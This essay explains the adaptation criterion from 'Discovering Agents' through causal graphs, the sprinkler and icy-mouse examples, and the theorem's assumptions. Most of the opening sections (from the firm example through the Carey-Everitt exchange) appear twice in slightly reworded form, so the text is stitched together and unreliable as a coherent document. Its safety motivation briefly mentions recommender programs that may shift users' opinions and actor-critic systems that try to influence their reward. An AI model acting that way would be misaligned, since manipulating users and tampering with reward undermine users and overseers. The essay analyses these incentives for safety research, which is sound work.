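# Adaptation to Changed Consequences as a Test of Agency

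## The proposal and the causal ideas behind it

Economists, philosophers and computer scientists roughly agree that an agent is a system that acts in pursuit of goals. People and firms are the standard cases. An economist writing a textbook names the agents at the outset and stipulates what they want. Nobody does this for a bacterium, a thermostat or a trained neural network, and people disagree about whether such things pursue goals at all.

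In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, most of them at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, proposed settling such cases by experiment. They define agents as systems that "would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world in a different ...". A policy is the rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. This proposal is called the "adaptation criterion" below. It tests whether a system acts for the sake of some result by changing how its actions lead to results, letting it find out, and seeing whether it starts to behave differently.

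Their first example is a firm that sets the price of its product to maximise profit. Suppose it can make the product for nothing and sells 100 − p units at a price of p. Its most profitable price is 50. If customers become more sensitive to price, so that it sells only 100 − 2p units, the most profitable price falls to 25, and a firm that learns of the change will probably move towards it. The firm chose the old price for the profit it brought in, so it had a reason to drop that price once the profit fell. A rock of just the right size to block a pipe also "achieves" something, but it will not grow if the pipe widens.

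Kenton and colleagues describe the outputs of an agent as "moved by reasons", an idea they credit to the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Dennett's intentional stance is the strategy of predicting a system by treating it as having beliefs and desires. They also draw on cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of control and feedback, in which Norbert Wiener and Ross Ashby described behaviour that adjusts itself to reach an objective. They think their criterion either competes with these two views or only makes them more exact, depending on how one reads the views.

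The proposal also borrows a third, odder idea from Scott Garrabrant's *Saving Time* (2021), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which is that "agency is time travel". He meant that an agent is a mechanism through which the future affects the past. It models the consequences of its possible actions and picks an action because of them, so a consequence helps to bring about something that happened earlier. This doesn't break physics. Garrabrant explains that an abstract model of the consequence comes before the action, and the physical consequence still comes after. The firm's revenue next month does not affect today's price, but the way its customers already respond to prices can shape that price before anyone buys anything.

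The criterion is less demanding than some related definitions. Richard Ngo's account of goal-directed systems, which Kenton and colleagues discuss, includes self-awareness, planning and coherence, and many things that adapt would not meet it. Alex Flint's "optimising system", a part of the universe that moves predictably towards a few target states, is closer to the criterion, but Flint does not specify which part of such a system is the agent and which is its surroundings. Decision theorists start from a decision-maker with an objective, so they need to know in advance who that is. Kenton and colleagues wanted to identify the decision-maker from the outside, and used the mathematics of cause and effect to do it.

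### Mr Jones and his sprinkler

A causal graph is a diagram of variables in which an arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first can directly change the second. Hammond, Everitt and colleagues, in *Causality: A Brief Introduction*, draw one with an arrow from a sprinkler to the greenness of the grass. In their example, the sprinkler is on 30% of the time. The grass is sure to become green when the sprinkler is on, and has a 30% chance of becoming green when it is off.

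With these numbers the grass is green 51% of the time (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3). Someone who sees green grass over the fence should put the chance that the sprinkler was on at 0.3 / 0.51, about 59%. Someone who makes the grass green with a can of paint learns nothing about the sprinkler, so the chance that it was on stays at 30%. The painter has carried out an intervention, which means replacing the process that normally determines a variable and leaving the other processes unchanged. Hammond, Everitt and colleagues follow the computer scientist Judea Pearl in defining causation through interventions. The sprinkler causes greenness because switching it on changes the grass, while painting the grass does not change the sprinkler.

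They add, in brackets, the condition that nobody predicts the intervention. If Mr Jones hears today that somebody will paint his lawn tomorrow, he may well leave the sprinkler off. An arrow that should not exist then seems to run from tomorrow's grass to today's sprinkler, because a person controls the tap.

To model the person, Hammond, Everitt and colleagues sort the variables into three kinds. Rain is a chance variable, since Mr Jones neither controls it nor wants it for itself. The sprinkler is a decision variable, something he chooses. Greenness is a utility variable, something he aims at. A causal graph with these labels that also shows which agent each decision and utility belongs to is a game graph. With a single agent, it is often called a causal influence diagram. An arrow from rain to the sprinkler means that Mr Jones can see the weather before he decides. His policy is then a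 rule such as "on when it is dry, off when it rains". If greenness is all he cares about, any policy that turns the sprinkler on in dry weather is optimal, whatever he does in the rain.

So far nothing in the graph shows how he came to have that policy. To show this, Kenton and colleagues adopt an idea from *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023). They pair each ordinary variable, which they call an object-level variable, with a mechanism variable that represents how the ordinary one depends on its causes. The mechanism variable for the grass is how this type of grass responds to water. The one for rain is the local climate, or at least how often it rains. The one for the sprinkler is Mr Jones's policy.

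Mechanism variables can have arrows between them, and these arrows carry the whole proposal. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, in a later post of the same series as the sprinkler example, imagine replacing the lawn with a type of grass that needs less water. Mr Jones would probably water it less. There is therefore an arrow from the grass's mechanism to the sprinkler's mechanism, which runs the opposite way to the ordinary arrow from sprinkler to grass. This is Garrabrant's backwards influence in a form that one can test. Write G for the grass's mechanism and S for the policy. The arrow from G to S exists if there are two settings of G, call them g and g′, such that

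P(S | do(G = g)) ≠ P(S | do(G = g′))

with every other variable held fixed. The "do" marks an intervention, as opposed to something merely observed.

If Mr Jones cares only about greenness, and the new grass stays green whether he waters it or not, he has no reason to stop watering. The prediction that he will stop holds only if he also minds the water bill or the bother. Grass that turned brown when watered would be a better test, because continuing to water it would defeat his purpose. A system may fail to respond to a change because it has no reason to, so an experimenter has to choose changes that alter which policy is best.

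Causal modellers usually assume that there are no arrows between mechanisms. For example, the law relating air temperature to altitude is the same in a mountainous country and a flat one, and altering the land would not alter the law. Kenton and colleagues point out that this assumption, the principle of independent causal mechanisms, fails for agents' decision rules and whatever those rules respond to. If the way grass takes up water changes, so does Mr Jones's decision rule. The criterion treats this kind of dependence as evidence of agency, but not as conclusive evidence, because mechanisms can depend on one another for other reasons. Kenton and colleagues therefore need further conditions to pick out the dependences that belong to an agent.

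### Changes a system can adapt to, and changes it cannot

Whether Mr Jones responds depends largely on when the change comes and whether he learns of it. If a contractor lays the new turf in March and tells him, he can work out a new watering routine before the dry season. But if a neighbour empties a bottle of weedkiller over the lawn after Mr Jones has set the timer and left for the weekend, the sprinkler will come on as before. It would be a mistake to conclude from this that he does not care about his grass.

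Hammond, Fox and colleagues distinguish interventions made before the agents choose their policies from interventions made afterwards. Agents know of the earlier kind and may choose differently because of it, but after the later kind they keep the policy they have, even if it no longer makes sense. Kenton and colleagues translate this distinction into the two layers of the graph. The new turf is a mechanism intervention, a lasting change to how part of the world works, made so that the system can adapt, and only this kind of intervention tests for agency. The weedkiller is an object-level intervention, a one-off change to a variable's value once the policy is fixed.

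They make this more concrete by supposing that the same situation recurs many times. Mr Jones gardens for many summers and learns only from past ones. A mechanism intervention is then a change that holds in every summer, and his policy is the routine he has settled into after enough summers. An object-level intervention is a change to a single summer after he has settled into that routine, and by construction he cannot prepare for it.

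Repetition also clarifies what "knew" means in the informal statement by Kenton and colleagues that an agent would act differently if it "knew" that the world worked differently (the quotation marks are theirs). If the test required real knowledge, one would have to decide whether a thing has a mind before asking whether it is an agent, which is no help with a bacterium. In the repeated version, knowing means having been exposed to the change for long enough that a policy capable of responding would have responded. The experimenter can meet this condition without a theory of minds, but it introduces a new ambiguity about how long is long enough.

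### Why anyone wanted a definition

Safety analysis motivated the proposal. Researchers had been drawing causal influence diagrams of AI systems to work out, before training, whether a system would have an incentive to manipulate its users, for example, or interfere with its own reward. The conclusions depend on the diagram, and whoever drew it had already decided which box was the agent's decision and which was its goal. In *Discovering when an agent is present in a system*, DeepMind's announcement of the work, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) asked how anyone knows that such a diagram accurately models a training setup.

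Two cases from the preprint show that the worry was practical. The first concerns programs that recommend content, which critics had suggested may push people towards extreme views because people with extreme views click more predictably. In 2021 Everitt and colleagues proposed rewarding such a program for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, whatever the user went on to click. In their diagram the user's changed opinions have no influence on the reward, so the program appears to have no incentive to change them. Kenton and colleagues pointed out that engineers often fit the predictions to records of past users. If people reacted to recommendations differently, those records would differ, and so would the predicted clicks and the trained program's recommendations. The program's policy therefore adapts to how people's opinions shift, which under the criterion is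 a sign that it influences them in a goal-directed way. Everitt and colleagues probably had another method of prediction in mind, for which their conclusion holds, but the same diagram represents both methods. Everitt is also an author of the preprint, so he was partly correcting his own work. Kenton and colleagues concluded that analysts can trust the older kind of diagram only if none of the mechanisms, apart from the policies, responds to another mechanism.

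The second case came from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, who raised it privately in 2019. In a common design for learning systems, a "critic" estimates how much reward each action will bring, and an "actor" picks actions by following the critic's advice. The critic adjusts its estimates to match the reward that arrives. If the diagram of this system shows the critic as the only agent, as seems natural, the standard analysis implies that the system is not trying to influence the reward. That is plainly wrong about a system that learns to get rewards. Under the criterion, the actor is an agent too, because its policy changes when the critic's way of giving advice changes. This corrects the diagram but does not complete the safety analysis, because the existing notion of an incentive covered only one agent. Kenton and colleagues say that a notion for two agents still has to be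 developed.

Ryan Carey, a co-author of *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, doubted that the criterion had solved the problem of finding agents. Commenting under Zachary Kenton's forum post *Discovering Agents* (2022), he wrote that the test works well once somebody has divided the variables into ordinary ones and mechanisms, but that a physical system does not come with that division, so one must first know what counts as its policy. He suspected that there may be no objectively right answer, and that the clear definition mainly shows how hard it is to identify agents. Everitt replied that in a repeated situation the division follows from the ordinary variables alone. He also wrote that the value of the work lay in clarifying concepts, and that whether practical discovery algorithms exist is "almost irrelevant". The preprint claims more than this, since it presents an algorithm for discovering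 agents from data. Carey's doubt seems to me the better guide to hard cases, where people usually disagree about what to call the policy.

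## The proposal and the causal ideas behind it

Economists, philosophers and computer scientists roughly agree that an agent is a system that acts in pursuit of goals. People and firms are the standard cases. Economists writing a textbook name the agents at the outset and stipulate what they want. Nobody stipulates goals for a bacterium, a thermostat or a trained neural network, and people disagree about whether such things pursue goals at all.

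In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) proposed to settle such cases by experiment. They define agents as systems that "would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world in a different ...". A policy is a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. Under this proposal, hereafter the "adaptation criterion", an experimenter tests whether a system acts for the sake of some result by changing how its actions lead to results, letting it find out, and seeing whether it behaves differently.

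The first example is a firm that sets its price to maximise profit. Suppose it can make its product at no cost and sells 100 − p units at a price of p. Its best price is 50. If customers become more sensitive to price, so that it sells only 100 − 2p units, the best price falls to 25, and a firm that learns of the change will probably move towards it. The firm chose the old price for the profit it brought in, so it had a reason to drop that price when the profit fell. A rock that is just the right size to block a pipe also "achieves" something, but it will not grow if the pipe widens.

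Kenton and colleagues describe an agent's outputs as "moved by reasons", an idea they credit to the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Dennett's intentional stance is the strategy of predicting a system by treating it as having beliefs and desires. They also draw on cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of control and feedback, in which Norbert Wiener and Ross Ashby described behaviour that adjusts itself to reach an objective. Kenton and colleagues think that whether their criterion is an alternative to these two views or only a more exact version of them depends on how one reads the views.

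The proposal also draws on a third, odder idea. In *Saving Time* (2021), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Scott Garrabrant wrote that "agency is time travel". He meant that an agent is a mechanism through which the future affects the past. The agent models the consequences of its possible actions and picks an action because of them, so a consequence helps to bring about something that happened earlier. Garrabrant explains that an abstract model of the consequence comes before the action, while the physical consequence still comes after. For example, a firm's revenue next month does not affect the price it sets today, but the way its customers already respond to prices can.

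The criterion is less demanding than some related definitions. Richard Ngo's account of goal-directed systems, which Kenton and colleagues discuss, includes self-awareness, planning and coherence, and many things that adapt would not meet it. Alex Flint's "optimising system", a part of the universe that moves predictably towards a few target states, is more similar to the criterion, but Flint leaves open which part of the system is the agent and which is its surroundings. Decision theorists, by contrast, start from a decision-maker with an objective, so they need to know in advance who that is. Kenton and colleagues wanted to identify the decision-maker from the outside, so they used the mathematics of cause and effect.

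### Mr Jones and his sprinkler

A causal graph is a diagram of variables in which an arrow means that changing one variable can directly change the other. *Causality: A Brief Introduction*, by Hammond, Everitt and colleagues, gives an example with an arrow from a sprinkler to the greenness of the grass. The sprinkler is on 30% of the time. The grass is certain to become green when the sprinkler is on, and has a 30% chance of becoming green when it is off.

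With these numbers the grass is green 51% of the time (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3). Someone who looks over the fence and sees green grass should put the chance that the sprinkler was on at 0.3 / 0.51, about 59%. Someone who paints the grass green learns nothing about the sprinkler, so the chance stays at 30%. Painting the grass is an intervention, which replaces the process that normally determines a variable and leaves the other processes as they were. Hammond, Everitt and colleagues follow the computer scientist Judea Pearl in defining causation through interventions. The sprinkler causes greenness because switching it on changes the grass, while painting the grass does not change the sprinkler.

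They add, in brackets, the condition that nobody predicts the intervention. If Mr Jones, who owns the lawn, hears today that somebody will paint it tomorrow, he may well leave the sprinkler off. This seems to create an arrow that should not exist, from tomorrow's grass to today's sprinkler, because a person controls the sprinkler and can act on what he expects.

To model the person, Hammond, Everitt and colleagues sort the variables into three kinds. Rain is a chance variable, because Mr Jones does not control it or want it for itself. The sprinkler is a decision variable, something he chooses. Greenness is a utility variable, something he aims at. A game graph is a causal graph labelled with these kinds and with the agent each decision and utility belongs to. When there is only one agent, it is often called a causal influence diagram. An arrow from rain to the sprinkler means that he can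 see the weather before he decides. His policy is then a rule such as "on when it is dry, off when it rains". If greenness is all he cares about, any policy that turns the sprinkler on in dry weather is optimal, whatever he does in the rain.

So far the graph doesn't show how he came to have that policy. Kenton and colleagues fill this gap with an idea from *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023). They pair each ordinary variable, which they call an object-level variable, with a mechanism variable that represents how the ordinary one depends on its causes. The mechanism variable for the grass is the way this type of grass responds to water. The one for rain is the local climate, or at least how often it rains. The one for the sprinkler is Mr Jones's policy.

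Mechanism variables can have arrows between them, and the whole proposal rests on these arrows. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, in a later post of the same series as the sprinkler example, imagine replacing the lawn with a type of grass that needs less water. Mr Jones would probably water it less. There is therefore an arrow from the grass's mechanism to the sprinkler's mechanism, which runs the opposite way to the ordinary arrow from sprinkler to grass. This is Garrabrant's backwards influence in a form that one can test. Write G for the grass's mechanism and S for the policy. The arrow from G to S exists if there are two settings of G, call them g and g′, such that

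P(S | do(G = g)) ≠ P(S | do(G = g′))

while the experimenter holds every other variable fixed. The "do" marks an intervention, as opposed to a mere observation.

If Mr Jones cares only about greenness, and the new grass stays green whether he waters it or not, he has no reason to stop watering. The prediction that he will stop holds only if he also minds the water bill or the bother. A grass that turned brown under the sprinkler would be a better test, because watering it would defeat his purpose. A system may fail to respond to a change simply because the change gave it no reason to, so an experimenter has to choose changes that alter which policy is best.

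Causal modellers usually assume that there are no arrows between mechanisms, which is called the principle of independent causal mechanisms. For example, the law that relates air temperature to altitude is the same in a mountainous country as in a flat one, and altering the land would not alter the law. Kenton and colleagues point out that this assumption fails for the decision rules of agents and for whatever those rules respond to. If grass took up water differently, Mr Jones's decision rule would change too. Under the criterion, this failure is evidence of an agent, but not conclusive evidence, because mechanisms can depend on one another for other reasons. Kenton and colleagues therefore need further conditions to identify the dependences that belong to an agent.

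### Changes a system can adapt to, and changes it cannot

Whether Mr Jones responds depends a good deal on when the change happens and whether he knows about it. If a contractor lays the new turf in March and tells him, he can work out a new watering routine before the dry season. But if a neighbour pours weedkiller over the lawn after Mr Jones has set the timer and left for the weekend, the sprinkler will come on as before. It would be wrong to conclude from this that he does not care about his grass.

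Hammond, Fox and colleagues distinguish interventions made before the agents choose their policies from those made afterwards. Agents know about the first kind and may choose differently because of it, but under the second they keep the policy they have, even if it no longer makes sense. Kenton and colleagues translate this distinction into the two layers of the graph. The new turf is a mechanism intervention, a lasting change to how part of the world works, which gives the system the chance to adapt. The weedkiller is an object-level intervention, a one-off change to a variable's value when the policy can no longer change. If a system fails to adapt to an object-level intervention, that is no evidence against its being an agent.

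They make this more concrete by imagining that the same situation repeats many times. Suppose Mr Jones gardens for many summers and learns only from past ones. A mechanism intervention is then a change that holds in every summer, and his policy is the routine he has settled into after enough summers. An object-level intervention is a change to a single summer after he has settled into that routine, and by construction he cannot prepare for it.

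Repetition also clarifies what it means for an agent to know about a change. Kenton and colleagues say informally that an agent would act differently if it "knew" that the world worked differently (the quotation marks are theirs). If the test required real knowledge, one would have to decide whether a thing has a mind before asking whether it is an agent, which is no help with a bacterium. In the repeated version, a system "knows" about the change once it has been exposed to it for long enough that a policy capable of responding would have responded. An experimenter can meet this condition without a theory of minds, but it introduces a new ambiguity about how long is long enough.

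### Why anyone wanted a definition

The motive for the proposal was safety analysis. Researchers had been drawing causal influence diagrams of AI systems to work out, before training, what a system would have an incentive to do, such as manipulate its users or interfere with its own reward. The conclusions depend on the diagram, and whoever drew it had already decided which box was the agent's decision and which was its goal. In *Discovering when an agent is present in a system*, DeepMind's announcement of the work, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) asked how anyone knows that such a diagram accurately models a training setup.

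Two cases from the preprint show that the worry was practical. The first is a program that recommends content. Critics had suggested that such programs may push people towards extreme views because people with extreme views click more predictably. In 2021 Everitt and colleagues proposed rewarding the program for the clicks that a model of the user's original opinions would predict, whatever the user went on to click. In their diagram the user's changed opinions have no influence on the reward, so the program appears to have no incentive to change them. Kenton and colleagues pointed out that engineers often fit these predictions to records of past users. If people reacted to recommendations differently, the records would differ, which would change the predicted clicks and therefore what the trained program recommends. Its policy adapts to how people's opinions shift, which under the criterion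 is a sign that it influences those opinions in a goal-directed way.

Everitt and colleagues probably had another method of prediction in mind, for which their conclusion holds, but the same diagram represents both methods. Everitt also co-wrote the preprint, so he was partly correcting his own work. He and his co-authors concluded that analysts can trust the older kind of diagram only if no mechanism other than the policies responds to another mechanism.

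The second case came from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, who raised it privately in 2019. In a common design for learning systems, an "actor" picks actions and a "critic" estimates how much reward each action will bring. The actor follows the critic's advice, and training pushes the critic's estimates towards the reward that arrives. If the diagram shows the critic as the only agent, as seems natural, the standard analysis implies that the system is not trying to influence the reward, which is plainly wrong about a system that learns to get rewards. Under the criterion, the actor is an agent too, because its policy changes when the critic's way of giving advice changes. This corrects the diagram, but the safety analysis is still unfinished because the existing notion of an incentive covered only one agent, and a version for two has yet to be developed.

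Ryan Carey, who co-wrote *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, commented under Zachary Kenton's forum post *Discovering Agents* (2022) that the test works well once somebody has divided the variables into ordinary ones and mechanisms, but that a physical system does not come with that division. Making the division requires knowing what counts as the system's policy. Carey suspected that there may be no objectively right answer, and that the clear definition mainly shows how hard it is to identify agents. Everitt replied that in a repeated situation the division follows from the ordinary variables alone. He also wrote that the value of the work lay in clarifying concepts, and that whether practical discovery algorithms exist is "almost irrelevant". That is a more modest position than the preprint's, which presents the algorithm for discovering agents from data as a headline result.

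The preprint appeared on 17 August 2022, and a revision followed a week later. The journal *Artificial Intelligence* published the article in 2023, with a more careful abstract. The 2022 abstract described an algorithm for discovering agents from empirical data. In the later version, which Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2024) presented again at an AI conference in *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*, the algorithm discovers "the presence of agents", "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions". The mention of variables matters because whether a system counts as an agent can depend on which variables the modeller includes.

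Other things can change the verdict too. MacDermott and colleagues note that adaptation comes at very different speeds: a person who feels the cold puts on a coat, while a species may grow warmer fur over many generations. For borderline systems, Kenton and colleagues say, the answer depends on whether one includes the creation process, meaning the design, training or selection that produced the system and its policy. It can also matter who knows of a change. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) extended the theory to interventions that only some of the agents can see. Suppose birds eat Mr Jones's grass seed and take a running sprinkler as a sign of fresh sowing. If he switches to a seed they cannot eat, he can water openly from the first day, but the birds will keep flying down until they have tasted it. So whether a system passes the test cannot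 be settled until the test specifies what must be free to change, over what time, and who must know of the change.

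## A mouse on ice: the test step by step

Kenton and colleagues first test their definition on a mouse in a row of three squares. The mouse starts in the middle and chooses left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse lands in the square it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slides into the opposite one. A piece of cheese lies in the right-hand square with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand square. The mouse cannot see the cheese before it moves. Getting the cheese is worth 1 to the mouse, and missing it is worth 0.

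The example has three object-level variables: the mouse's choice, its position, and whether it gets the cheese. The choice influences the position, which influences whether the mouse gets the cheese. The mechanism for the position is the number p, the mechanism for the cheese is the number q, and the mechanism for the choice is the mouse's rule. That rule is just "go right" or "go left", since the mouse learns nothing before it moves. The choice is clearly the decision and the cheese is clearly the goal, but the aim is to establish this by experiment, starting with unlabeled variables and mechanisms.

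### When the best choice flips

A mouse that chooses right can get the cheese in two ways. It can keep its footing when the cheese is on the right, or slip when the cheese is on the left. Its chance of success is therefore

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

If the mouse chooses left, the chance is p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = 0.075 + 0.225 = 0.30, so right is better by 0.40. In general, the advantage of right over left is (2p − 1)(2q − 1), and the best choice depends only on the sign of this product.

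| p (lands where it chose) | q (cheese on the right) | Chance of cheese, choosing right | Chance of cheese, choosing left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.42 | right |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.50 | either |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |

If the experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left (q = 0.1), a mouse that learns of this should start going left. It should also start going left if p falls to 0.25, because it would then usually slide to the side it was trying to avoid. But if p falls only to 0.6, right is still the better choice, so the mouse has no reason to change. An experimenter who tried only this change would see no response and might class the mouse with the rock.

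Kenton and colleagues are a little careless about this in their forum post, where they write that the mouse will adapt if it knows that the ice has become more slippery. With their numbers, that is true only if slipping becomes more likely than not. Making ordinary ice more slippery would presumably only bring p down towards 0.5, where the choice stops mattering, so the most natural way to change the floor could never reveal that the mouse is an agent. This calculation assumes a mouse that always takes the better option. A real mouse might be less decisive and try the left more often as the advantage of going right shrank from 0.40 to 0.16, which would count as a response.

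The last row of the table shows another way the test can miss an agent. If the experimenter reverses both the ice and the cheese, the two changes cancel and going right is still best, so the mouse does not change its behavior. The procedure therefore changes one thing at a time.

### Drawing the arrows

The first stage is leave-one-out causal discovery. The experimenter picks two of the six variables, say q and the mouse's rule, and holds the other four fixed by intervention. She sets q to one value, then another. If the rule changes, she draws an arrow from q to the rule. She repeats this for all 30 ordered pairs of variables.

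With p held at 0.75, the rule is "right" when q is 0.9 and "left" when q is 0.1, so there is an arrow from q to the rule. With q held at 0.9, changing p from 0.75 to 0.25 also flips the rule, so there is an arrow from p to the rule. There is no arrow from the rule to p, because the ice stays the same whatever the mouse does. There is also no arrow directly from the choice to the cheese, because once the experimenter fixes the mouse's position, its choice doesn't affect whether it gets the cheese.

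She ends up with seven arrows. Two connect the object-level variables in a chain, three connect each mechanism to the variable it governs, and two run from p and q to the mouse's rule. Kenton and colleagues' algorithm then checks the graph and stops with an error if there is any other kind of arrow, such as one from an object-level variable to a mechanism, or if any variable doesn't have exactly one mechanism.

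One clear response is enough to establish an arrow, but ruling one out requires the experimenter to try all the settings of the other variables, which makes the procedure slow. In reply to a question under the forum post by Kenton and colleagues, Kenton guessed that the number of steps grows with the square of the number of variables, though he said he had not considered it in detail. That is right for the number of pairs. But for each pair the algorithm also runs through the combinations of settings of all the remaining variables, and the number of combinations at least doubles with every variable added. If every variable has just two settings, the mouse example needs at most 480 comparisons, while a system with twenty variables could need almost a hundred million. According to the preprint, faster methods exist for those willing to make more assumptions.

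### Cheese as a goal, position as a means

The mouse's rule responds to both p and q, so the test has not yet distinguished them. But the mouse wants the cheese for its own sake, and cares which square it lands in only because of the cheese. To show this difference, the experimenter has to cut variables off from their effects.

She does so with what Kenton and colleagues call a structural mechanism intervention. This is a lasting change to a variable's mechanism that makes the variable ignore its ordinary causes. If V is the variable and m is the new setting of its mechanism, the condition is

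P(V | the causes of V, do(mechanism of V = m)) = P(V | do(mechanism of V = m)).

After such a change, knowing the causes of V no longer helps to predict V. The change is lasting, so the mouse has a chance to learn about it. In this example, setting q to 0.5 makes the cheese independent of the mouse's position, because the mouse then gets the cheese half the time wherever it lands. Giving the mouse cheese on every trial would do the same. Setting p to 0.5 makes its position independent of its choice.

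Kenton and colleagues call an arrow from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V terminal if it meets two conditions. V's mechanism must still respond to W's when W no longer affects anything further along, and it must stop responding when V no longer affects anything. The idea is that an agent's rule responds to what the agent values even if nothing else follows from it, but stops responding once the agent's actions make no difference.

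The arrow from q to the mouse's rule is terminal. In the model, getting the cheese has no further effects, so there is nothing to cut, and the response persists. If the experimenter now sets p to 0.5, the advantage (2p − 1)(2q − 1) is zero whatever q is, so the mouse has no reason to prefer one side and stops responding to where the cheese usually lies. The arrow from p to the rule is not terminal, because when the experimenter sets q to 0.5, the advantage is zero whatever p is, and the mouse stops responding to the ice.

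The second algorithm uses these findings to label the variables. A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow runs into its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal arrow runs out of its mechanism. Every other variable is a chance variable. So the choice is a decision, the cheese is a utility and the position is a chance variable. Decisions and utilities linked by terminal arrows belong to the same agent, and this example has only one agent.

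Suppose a second mouse has no interest in cheese but likes the right-hand square itself, perhaps because it is warm. With the original numbers both mice always go right, so watching them under those conditions, even for a year, would not tell them apart. When the experimenter sets q to 0.5 and then lowers p from 0.75 to 0.25, the first mouse doesn't care, but the second switches to going left because that is now more likely to get it to the warm square. For the second mouse the arrow from p is terminal, and the experimenter lists position as its goal.

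The procedure is less informative about whether the mouse likes or dislikes cheese. A mouse that disliked cheese would go left when q is 0.9 and right when q is 0.1, but it would produce the same seven arrows and the same labels as a mouse that liked cheese. The experimenter would have to look at which way the rule changed to tell them apart.

An analyst can also start from a game graph she trusts and use a third algorithm to work out which arrows the experiments would show. If a change in how a variable behaves could alter what the decision-maker ought to do, she draws an arrow from that variable's mechanism to the decision-maker's rule. She marks the arrow as terminal if the variable is one of the agent's utilities and the decision influences it without passing through another of them. For the mouse, this recovers the arrows from p and q, and only the one from q is terminal. Kenton and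 colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, going from a game graph to the mechanisms and back returns the same game graph. Starting from the mechanisms can lose information, because a game graph cannot represent a mechanism that responds to others without being an agent's rule. The click-prediction model described earlier, which engineers fit to records of past users, is one such mechanism.

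### What the theorem assumes

Kenton and colleagues give two sets of conditions for trusting the procedure. The looser set guarantees that it finds every real decision. The modeller must have included the agent's goal, or something on the way to it, among the variables. The goal must matter enough to the agent to shape its behaviour, so a mouse that has just eaten would be a bad subject. The experimenter must be able to make changes that alter the best policy, and must make them in a way that lets the agent respond. The procedure may still produce false positives, labelling variables as decisions when no agent chooses them.

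To exclude false positives, they make five stronger assumptions:

1. Each agent's decisions and utilities are connected through the effects of those decisions, and are separate from everyone else's. This excludes, for example, two agents that share a single goal.
2. Every agent chooses optimally in every situation it might face, whatever mechanism interventions the experimenter has made. With several agents this means a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which each agent's rule is the best reply to the others' in every part of the game.
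3. Every agent ranks its possible rules in a fixed order and uses the order to break ties.
4. Only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal arrows.
5. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any deterministic way. For the mouse, she can make its position copy its choice, reverse it, or be always left or always right.

The theorem applies to systems that really are games, meaning that some of their variables are decisions and utilities belonging to agents. If such a system meets all five assumptions, the procedure recovers its game graph exactly.

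The proof that she finds every decision follows the same steps as the mouse example. She makes the decision's effect pass unchanged along the chain to the utility, so that one option gives 1 and the other gives 0. The agent picks the option that gives 1. She then reverses the last link, and the agent switches, which establishes the arrow. When she cuts the decision off from its effects, all rules become equally good and the agent has no reason to switch, so the arrow is terminal.

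A real mouse could easily violate the tie-breaking assumption. When p is 0.5, it makes no difference which way the mouse sets off, but it might still head for the side where the cheese usually is, out of habit or because it has not understood the ice. The experimenter would then see the mouse still responding to q after its choice had stopped mattering. She would conclude that the arrow was not terminal and that the mouse was not an agent, even if everything it did was for the sake of the cheese.

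### Whether the fourth assumption begs the question

The assumption that only decisions have incoming terminal arrows looks very much like the conclusion. The theorem is supposed to establish that the procedure labels all decisions, and nothing else, as decisions. The procedure labels a variable a decision if it has an incoming terminal arrow, so the "nothing else" half follows almost immediately from the assumption, and the preprint proves it in a few lines. The objection is correct for this half. It doesn't apply to the argument that the procedure finds every decision, which uses only the other four assumptions.

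Kenton and colleagues defend the assumption as a much weaker form of the principle of independent causal mechanisms. The full principle rules out any response of one mechanism to another, while their version rules out only terminal dependence. For example, high pressure in a water pipe wears down a valve, and the pressure depends on how far the valve opens. If an engineer changes how the pressure responds to the valve, the valve will wear differently, so there is an arrow from the pressure's mechanism to the valve's. But nobody would call the valve an agent. To test whether the arrow is terminal, the experimenter can stop the valve from influencing the pressure, then keep the pressure high for a year and low for a year. The valve still wears faster at high pressure. A terminal arrow would have disappeared once the valve lost its influence, so this one is not terminal, and the valve is not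 labelled an agent.

The click-prediction model fails in the same way. It responds to shifts in people's opinions, but the predicted clicks have no effects in the diagram, so there is nothing to cut that could make the response disappear. The definition of a terminal arrow therefore excludes many ordinary dependences even without the assumption.

The assumption still has to exclude one kind of mechanism, which responds to a result only while its own output influences that result but isn't an agent's rule. It is hard to see how such a pattern could arise unless something had worked out or tried out the consequences of different outputs, through planning, learning, selection or design. Someone who accepts the adaptation criterion as a definition will count anything with this pattern as an agent's decision, and so will grant the assumption. For that person, the theorem is a useful check that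 the procedure applies the definition correctly. But the theorem is no argument against someone who doubts that natural selection is an agent, because it assumes that the doubtful cases do not exist.

### How repeated trials make a rule measurable

The experimenter can observe or set five of the mouse's six variables. She can see the choice, the position and the cheese, and she can set p and q by changing the floor and moving the cheese. She can't directly observe the sixth, the mouse's rule. Kenton and colleagues get around this by putting the mouse in the same box repeatedly, as with Mr Jones's summers.

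After a lasting change to the ice or the cheese, the experimenter waits until the mouse's behaviour has settled, then measures the rule by recording a long run of choices. She can measure the other mechanisms the same way. If she did not know p, for example, she could estimate it from a hundred trials with a standard error of about 0.04. According to a footnote in the preprint, complete precision would take infinitely many trials.

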